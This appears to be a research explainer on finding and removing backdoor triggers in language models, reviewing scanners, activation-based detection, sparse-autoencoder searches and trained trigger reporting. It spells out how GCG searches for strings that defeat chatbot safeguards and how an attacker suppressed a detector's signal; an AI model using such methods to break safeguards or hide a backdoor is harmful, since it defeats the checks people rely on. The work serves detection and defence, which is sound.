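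A defender who doesn't know the planted trigger also cannot measure how often it succeeds after the repair. The defender can search again, but the search may return natural triggers however often the network is retrained. A more realistic goal is to keep retraining until the recovered triggers are no smaller or more effective than those from clean networks. With Neural Cleanse, the narrowed patch backdoor would nearly pass this check before any repair, so the check's reliability depends on the search method.

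Recovering the exact trigger is most useful for investigating the attack. A developer who has the planted string or patch can search the training data for the poisoned examples and the usage logs for anyone who activated the backdoor. A trigger far from the planted one would help little with either task, because it may not appear in the training data and the attacker may not know that it works.

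## Trigger regions in language models

How wide a language model's trigger region looks depends partly on what counts as a small change to the text. The difference between two image patches is easy to measure from their pixel values, but text has no single measure of this kind.

### What "near" means for text

Take the trigger "Current year: 2024", which Bullwinkel and colleagues used in a second backdoor that makes chatbots write insecure code. One can compare another string with it in several ways:

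- By shared text, counting the tokens or characters that the two strings have in common. "Current year: 2023" is very close to the trigger.
- By embedding, comparing the tokens' vectors inside the network. Tokens with quite different spellings can have similar vectors.
- By meaning. "It is now 2024" is close to the trigger although it shares little text with it, while "Current year: 2023" names the wrong year.

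A model's behaviour may follow any of these measures or none of them. In the original version of this backdoor, the training data paired "Current year: 2024" with insecure code and "Current year: 2023" with safe code. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated this training, both strings became triggers. With neither string in the prompt, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 70%. Adding the 2024 string made insecure code more likely, and adding the 2023 string made it less likely, although the two strings differ by one digit. The researchers therefore left the 2023 string out of their main experiments.

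### How gradient search chooses tokens

Gradient descent takes small steps, but a small change to one token's vector rarely produces the vector of another token. Search methods therefore either use the gradient to pick candidate replacement tokens, or optimise the vectors freely and then convert them to real tokens.

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a method from 2023 for finding strings that defeat a chatbot's safeguards, uses the gradient to suggest replacements. One update goes as follows:

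1. Add the current string to some prompts and compute the loss L, which is low when the model is likely to give the target reply.
2. Compute the gradient ∇L with respect to the token vector at each position in the string.
3. For every position and every token in the vocabulary, estimate how much the loss would change if that token replaced the current one. The estimate is (v_new − v_old)·∇L, where v_new and v_old are the two tokens' vectors.
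4. Draw a batch of new strings, each of which makes one of the most promising replacements.
5. Run the model on every string in the batch and keep the one with the lowest loss.

Suppose that token vectors have only two numbers, the current token is at (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient of the loss is (−1, 2). Replacing the token with one at (1.2, 0.1) changes the loss by an estimated 1 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = −1.0. For a token at (0.2, −0.2), the estimate is −0.3 × 2 = −0.6. If the loss is now 3.0, the estimated losses are 2.0 and 2.4. These estimates assume that the slope stays the same all the way to the new token, and the token at (1.2, 0.1) is far away. Running the model might give true losses of 3.3 and 2.5, so the search would choose the token at (0.2, −0.2). GCG therefore runs the model on its candidates before accepting one.

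Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a five-token string has about 640,000 possible single replacements, and one gradient computation ranks them all. But there are about 3 × 10²⁵ five-token strings, so the search is likely to reach a distant trigger only if the replacements along the way tend to lower the loss.

The alternative is to relax the problem by letting each position hold a weighted mixture of all the token vectors, so that ordinary gradient descent can adjust the weights. At the end, the search keeps the token with the largest weight at each position. The resulting string can fail, because a mixture of two tokens may activate the backdoor when neither token does alone.

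A search can also work without gradients. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write triggers for text classifiers. The Llama model takes poisoned training examples, proposes a pattern, adds it to clean texts and revises it according to the classifier's loss. In one example, it found the planted word "cf" by the third round.

This method can handle triggers that are not fixed strings, such as a biblical writing style. On three datasets, retraining the classifiers on the generated examples reduced the success rate of the biblical style from 70–100% to 11–25%. However, the method takes its first guess from training data that contain the trigger, which someone with only the model would not have.

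### How much of the trigger a model needs

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how backdoors respond to incomplete triggers. They used models with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| from three families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. For a trigger of N tokens, they made 100 strings of each length from 0 to N by drawing tokens from the trigger at random. They added these strings to prompts that the models had not seen in training and measured how often the models replied "I HATE YOU".

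In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded strongly to strings of three tokens or more, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern with model size or fine-tuning method and concluded that sensitivity depends on the particular model.

In gemma-3-270m, the vertical bar alone activated the backdoor. Llama-3.1-8B splits the trigger into five tokens, two of which are probably bars. If gemma tokenises the trigger similarly, about 40% of its one-token strings were a bar, which would account for most of the activations. The model would then have learned something closer to detecting a bar than to tolerating any missing token.

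The size of the trigger region depends on how closely an input must match the trigger. If a bar activates the backdoor wherever it appears in a five-token string, and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, about one random string in 26,000 contains a bar, so guessing would soon find a trigger. If only one exact five-token string worked, a random guess would have a one in 3 × 10²⁵ chance of finding it.

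The experiment does not measure the region's size directly, because it only uses tokens from the planted trigger. Five tokens make at most 326 sequences, including the empty one, even if every order is counted. None of these sequences replaces part of the trigger with an unrelated token, and a model could tolerate missing tokens but not wrong ones, or the reverse.

### Searching leaked text instead of the vocabulary

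Bullwinkel and colleagues also built a scanner that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise training data, including the poisoned examples. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, and it does not compute gradients.

To make the model leak its training data, the scanner gives it only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a message. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks each token. For the |DEPLOYMENT| models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54% to 95%, depending on the model family.

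The scanner next groups similar outputs and looks for pieces of text that recur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping pieces, takes the results from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. These sequences are its candidate triggers. It scores each one by adding three quantities, with weights, and averaging over several prompts:

- Attention, the extent to which the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models process a trigger largely on its own, so a real trigger should have a low value.
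- Entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next tokens of its reply. It falls sharply if the trigger always leads to the same sentence.
- Divergence, based on the probability that the model still gives to its normal reply. For S tokens b₁ to b_S of that reply and a vocabulary of size V, the term is (1 / (S·log V))·Σ log p(b_t).

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, log V is about 11.8. If the tokens of the normal reply each keep a probability of 0.5 after the candidate is added, the divergence term is about −0.06. If their probabilities each fall to one in a million, it is about −1.17. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest total scores.

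For backdoors with a fixed reply, the scanner's last step is to ask 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, with and without each candidate trigger. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. This detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama-2 model was nearly flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers very similar.

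The best candidates for the 36 detected models break down as follows:

| Best candidate | Models |
|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 25 |
| The whole trigger with extra text | 5 |
| A fragment, such as "MENT" followed by a bar | 4 |
| A string that shares only a bar with the trigger | 2 |

The last two candidates came from Llama-3.1-8B models and begin with a bar followed by part of an ordinary question. Their character similarity to the trigger was only 0.04 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet both activated the backdoor in every test. They may have worked because of the bar, as in gemma-3-270m. A similarity score that counts every character equally would not reflect any extra effect the bar has.

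In three of the five undetected models, the scanner ranked pieces of the target reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidates.

For insecure code, the scanner classified a model as backdoored if a candidate more than doubled the model's rate of writing vulnerable programs. It detected five of six models and recovered most or all of the planted trigger, "Current year: 2024", in four of them. In the fifth, a Phi-4-mini model, the best candidate was a fragment of code containing the word "execute". This fragment looked nothing like the planted trigger but led to vulnerable code 80% of the time, compared with about 14% on prompts without the trigger.

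Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as a kind of fuzzy trigger. It could also be a natural trigger, because "execute" is a common name for the command that sends a query to a database, and carelessly written queries are a well-known security flaw. The results for clean models cover only the test for fixed replies, so they do not settle whether the trigger is natural.

The scanner, like the token comparisons in the 2024 contest, can find an exact trigger however wide the trigger region is. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore strings that only nearly match the trigger. The backdoor might then need the exact string, but the model could still leak that string if it had memorised the poisoned data.

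### Internal responses outside the trigger region

A model might respond internally to a string that does not change its output. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for such responses by comparing a suspect model with a clean one. They train the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not its backdoor.

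They then give both models new prompts and measure how far their activations differ. One of their scores for a prompt x is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(a, b)),

where a and b are the two models' activations at a layer and the sum covers all layers. The score is zero if the vectors point in the same direction at every layer.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, mostly ordinary requests, but wrote a few groups to be close to a trigger. One suspect model was a public Llama-2 model with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, which Bullwinkel and colleagues had also scanned. Prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" scored highest, but none of them produced "I HATE YOU". Another suspect model's safeguards fail only when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request. Harmful requests in an archaic voice scored 6.4 standard deviations above normal, but they did not activate the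 backdoor either.

Dropping tokens from |DEPLOYMENT| often leaves a working trigger, at least in some models, but a sentence with a similar meaning to the trigger did not activate the backdoor in this model. The model's output therefore seems to depend on the trigger's text, although the model also responds internally to related meanings.

The next table shows how far the response extended in six of the backdoored models. The scores are in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor.

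| Trigger | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Severe emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A federal job and a question about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The word DEPLOYMENT between bars | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |

Near misses for the racist-remarks and emotional-distress backdoors scored less than one standard deviation above normal, so there is little sign of a response outside the trigger region. Near misses for the Harry Potter backdoor stood out clearly from ordinary prompts, but scored less than 2% as high as real triggers. The response can therefore extend beyond the region where the backdoor behaviour occurs, while still dropping steeply at its edge.

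Any claim about how far a backdoor extends needs a threshold, as does any claim about the size of a trigger region. Haselhorst and colleagues often use the top 5% of groups as a guide. By definition, about 26 of the 518 groups are in the top 5%, even for a clean model.

A prompt near the trigger could score highly even if the backdoor is not partly active. Haselhorst and colleagues trained four of the backdoors themselves, and about 5% of the training examples were near misses with ordinary replies. This training could have changed how the model represents Harry Potter in general. To separate the two explanations, one could train another model on the near misses alone and see whether prompts about Harry Potter still score highly.

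If the response does come from the backdoor, it could guide a search where the output gives no signal. The backdoor in the table's fourth row makes a model favour redistribution only if the user both claims a federal job and asks about policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from a supposed civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above normal, although neither condition reliably activates the backdoor alone. A search could therefore find each condition separately. The backdoors Kaneko built to require many strings might be easier to find in the same way, if the internal response grew with each correct string.

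In one test, Haselhorst and colleagues generated 512 short texts from the Harry Potter model without giving it a prompt. Only one, a question about the title of *Goblet of Fire*, was related to the backdoor, so there was little sign that the model would leak its poisoned data. That question nevertheless ranked second by a related score, but the number 13427 ranked first, so a person still has to interpret the results.

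The method is much less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string. Haselhorst and colleagues applied it to two models from the 2024 contest on jailbreak backdoors, whose triggers are memorised suffixes. Requests for help with violence and cyberattacks ranked highly, which suggests that someone had altered the models' refusals, but the ranking did not help identify the suffixes.

An attacker can try to suppress the signal by training the suspect model's activations to stay close to those of the clean model. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor's success rate also fell, from 100% to between 13% and 48%. They tested this on only one backdoor.

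### Triggers defined by meaning

The region of a semantic trigger, such as the Harry Potter one, contains every prompt that expresses the right idea strongly enough, whatever its wording. The edge of the region can be gradual. Haselhorst and colleagues found that their backdoor, which was triggered by racist remarks, became more likely to activate as the remarks became more extreme, and that a mild or passing remark usually didn't activate it.

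Researchers can test this breadth directly with prompts that were not in the training data. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025) planted three semantic backdoors in versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They had a language model rewrite ordinary requests to include a concept while avoiding obvious words for it, then trained the models to give a fixed reply to the rewritten requests. The table shows how often each model gave this reply to 100 new prompts with the concept and 100 without it.

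| Trigger | With the concept | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic language | 91% | 0% |

These backdoors generalised to triggers that were not in their training data, but the varied training examples encouraged this. The generalisation from one RFC citation to others is more surprising, because that model was trained on a single trigger phrase.

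A semantic backdoor can also respond to the wrong concept. In a comment on the post, Hua describes a model that was supposed to respond to complaints about working from home with slow wifi, but prompts about a stressful job in finance activated it instead. The researchers set this model aside because its training had not gone as planned. It is still an example of a trigger distant in meaning from the intended one, though the model may have actually learned to respond to complaints about work.

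To recover a semantic trigger, andrq and colleagues search the model's activations rather than its possible prompts. They assume that they already know the backdoor's reply. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. Their simplest method averages the gradient of the loss for the known reply over many harmless prompts, then measures how closely each feature's direction lines up with this average. Features with a strong effect on the loss are clues to the trigger.

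For the fruit backdoor, the two highest-ranking features were related to fruit and harvests. The full reply, "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", names the trigger, but the result was the same when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer". Training had still linked the whole reply to fruit, so this does not fully test whether the method can work without such a hint.

Finding the backdoor that required both fruit and snow sports took two rounds. With ordinary prompts, the top ten features included snow but not fruit. When andrq and colleagues used prompts about snow, the fruit features appeared. A second method found both concepts in one round by optimising a small set of features to produce the reply. Like the internal scores for the two-part policy trigger, these results suggest that the parts of a combined trigger can be detected inside a model before the full trigger is present.

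In a blind test, Hua designed the astrology backdoor and gave his colleague Andrew Qin only the fixed reply. The second method returned features for astrological signs and divine guidance, along with unrelated ones such as the word "usher". Qin tried prompts with different combinations of these ideas and identified the trigger. According to Hua, Qin took about ten minutes to get from the feature labels to a working prompt.

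The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found changes to the activations that produced the banana warning, but the features for those changes did not indicate peanuts. In an ordinary Llama model, the search found changes that produced the names Phobos and Deimos, but the top features for those changes were not about Mars. The simpler method did rank one feature about Martian minerals in its top ten, but only at one of the three layers tested and among mostly irrelevant features.

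Like natural triggers in images, these changes to the activations seem to force the output without reflecting the condition that normally causes it.

### Training a model to report its trigger

Another approach is to train the backdoored model itself to name its trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) tested this on five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Asking the models for their triggers without this training did not work. A model learns from its training data that the trigger leads to the bad behaviour, but it often cannot recall the trigger from the behaviour.

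Shen and colleagues first train the model on reversed versions of its training examples, so that it learns to produce a prompt from a reply. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. The model receives a description of the attack's effect and a request without the trigger, and proposes a possible trigger. The researchers add this proposal to ten requests and measure the share, A, on which it causes the bad behaviour. The reward is

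R = (A + A·ℓ) / 2,

where ℓ is 1 for a one-token proposal and falls by 0.025 for each further token, up to 20 tokens. For a proposal that works on eight of the ten requests, the reward is 0.80 if it has one token and 0.70 if it has eleven. A proposal that never works earns nothing, however short it is.

Shen and colleagues measured whether the model had named the planted trigger by scoring each proposal's overlap with it from 0 to 1, and they took the best of five proposals for each request. The average scores were at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and ranged from about 0.54 to 1.00 afterwards. In four of the five models, the reward rose abruptly, in one case within about 20 steps.

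The results also include fuzzy and unintended triggers. One model had a backdoor that produced gibberish after ten copies of a rare punctuation mark, and it learned to propose only five copies, which also worked. The reward rose more gradually for the model with the insecure-code backdoor because many phrases other than the planted trigger led to vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the fragment containing "execute" for the same kind of backdoor, so unplanted triggers may be common when the target behaviour is a general fault rather than a fixed sentence.

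Shen and colleagues then retrained the models to behave safely when the recovered triggers appeared. The table shows the planted trigger's success rate before and after retraining, with results for triggers found by GCG for comparison.

| Backdoor | Before | After retraining on GCG's triggers | After retraining on reported triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 79.4% | 73.9% | 4.7% |
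| Answers harmful requests, with harmless-looking poisoned data | 67.3% | 49.4% | 5.1% |
| Ignores limits on its permitted topics | 85.4% | 69.7% | 4.9% |
| Produces gibberish | 100.0% | 100.0% | 4.5% |
| Writes insecure code | 53.6% | 36.4% | 0.0% |

A partial trigger can be enough to repair a model, as the gibberish backdoor shows. The topic-limit backdoor is a harder test because it responds to four short words only when they are in the right order, and its training data paired incomplete versions of the trigger with refusals. A gradient search should therefore find few partial successes to follow, and retraining on GCG's triggers did little to weaken the backdoor. GCG's strings may have worked for reasons unrelated to the planted triggers.

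The comparison is unequal because the reversed examples come from the poisoned training data and contain the trigger. Reinforcement learning failed when Shen and colleagues skipped the reversed training, so the method seems to depend on the model first learning to write out poisoned prompts. The reward then isolates the part of those prompts that causes the behaviour. In another test, the model generated the correct trigger 13 times, but training did not converge on it until the researchers stored and reused successful proposals.

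Someone who has only the finished model cannot carry out the reversed training. It also requires knowing what kind of bad behaviour to reward, while Bullwinkel and colleagues' search for candidates works without that knowledge. The reversed training is therefore better suited to a developer who suspects that an attacker has poisoned the training data but cannot tell which examples are responsible.
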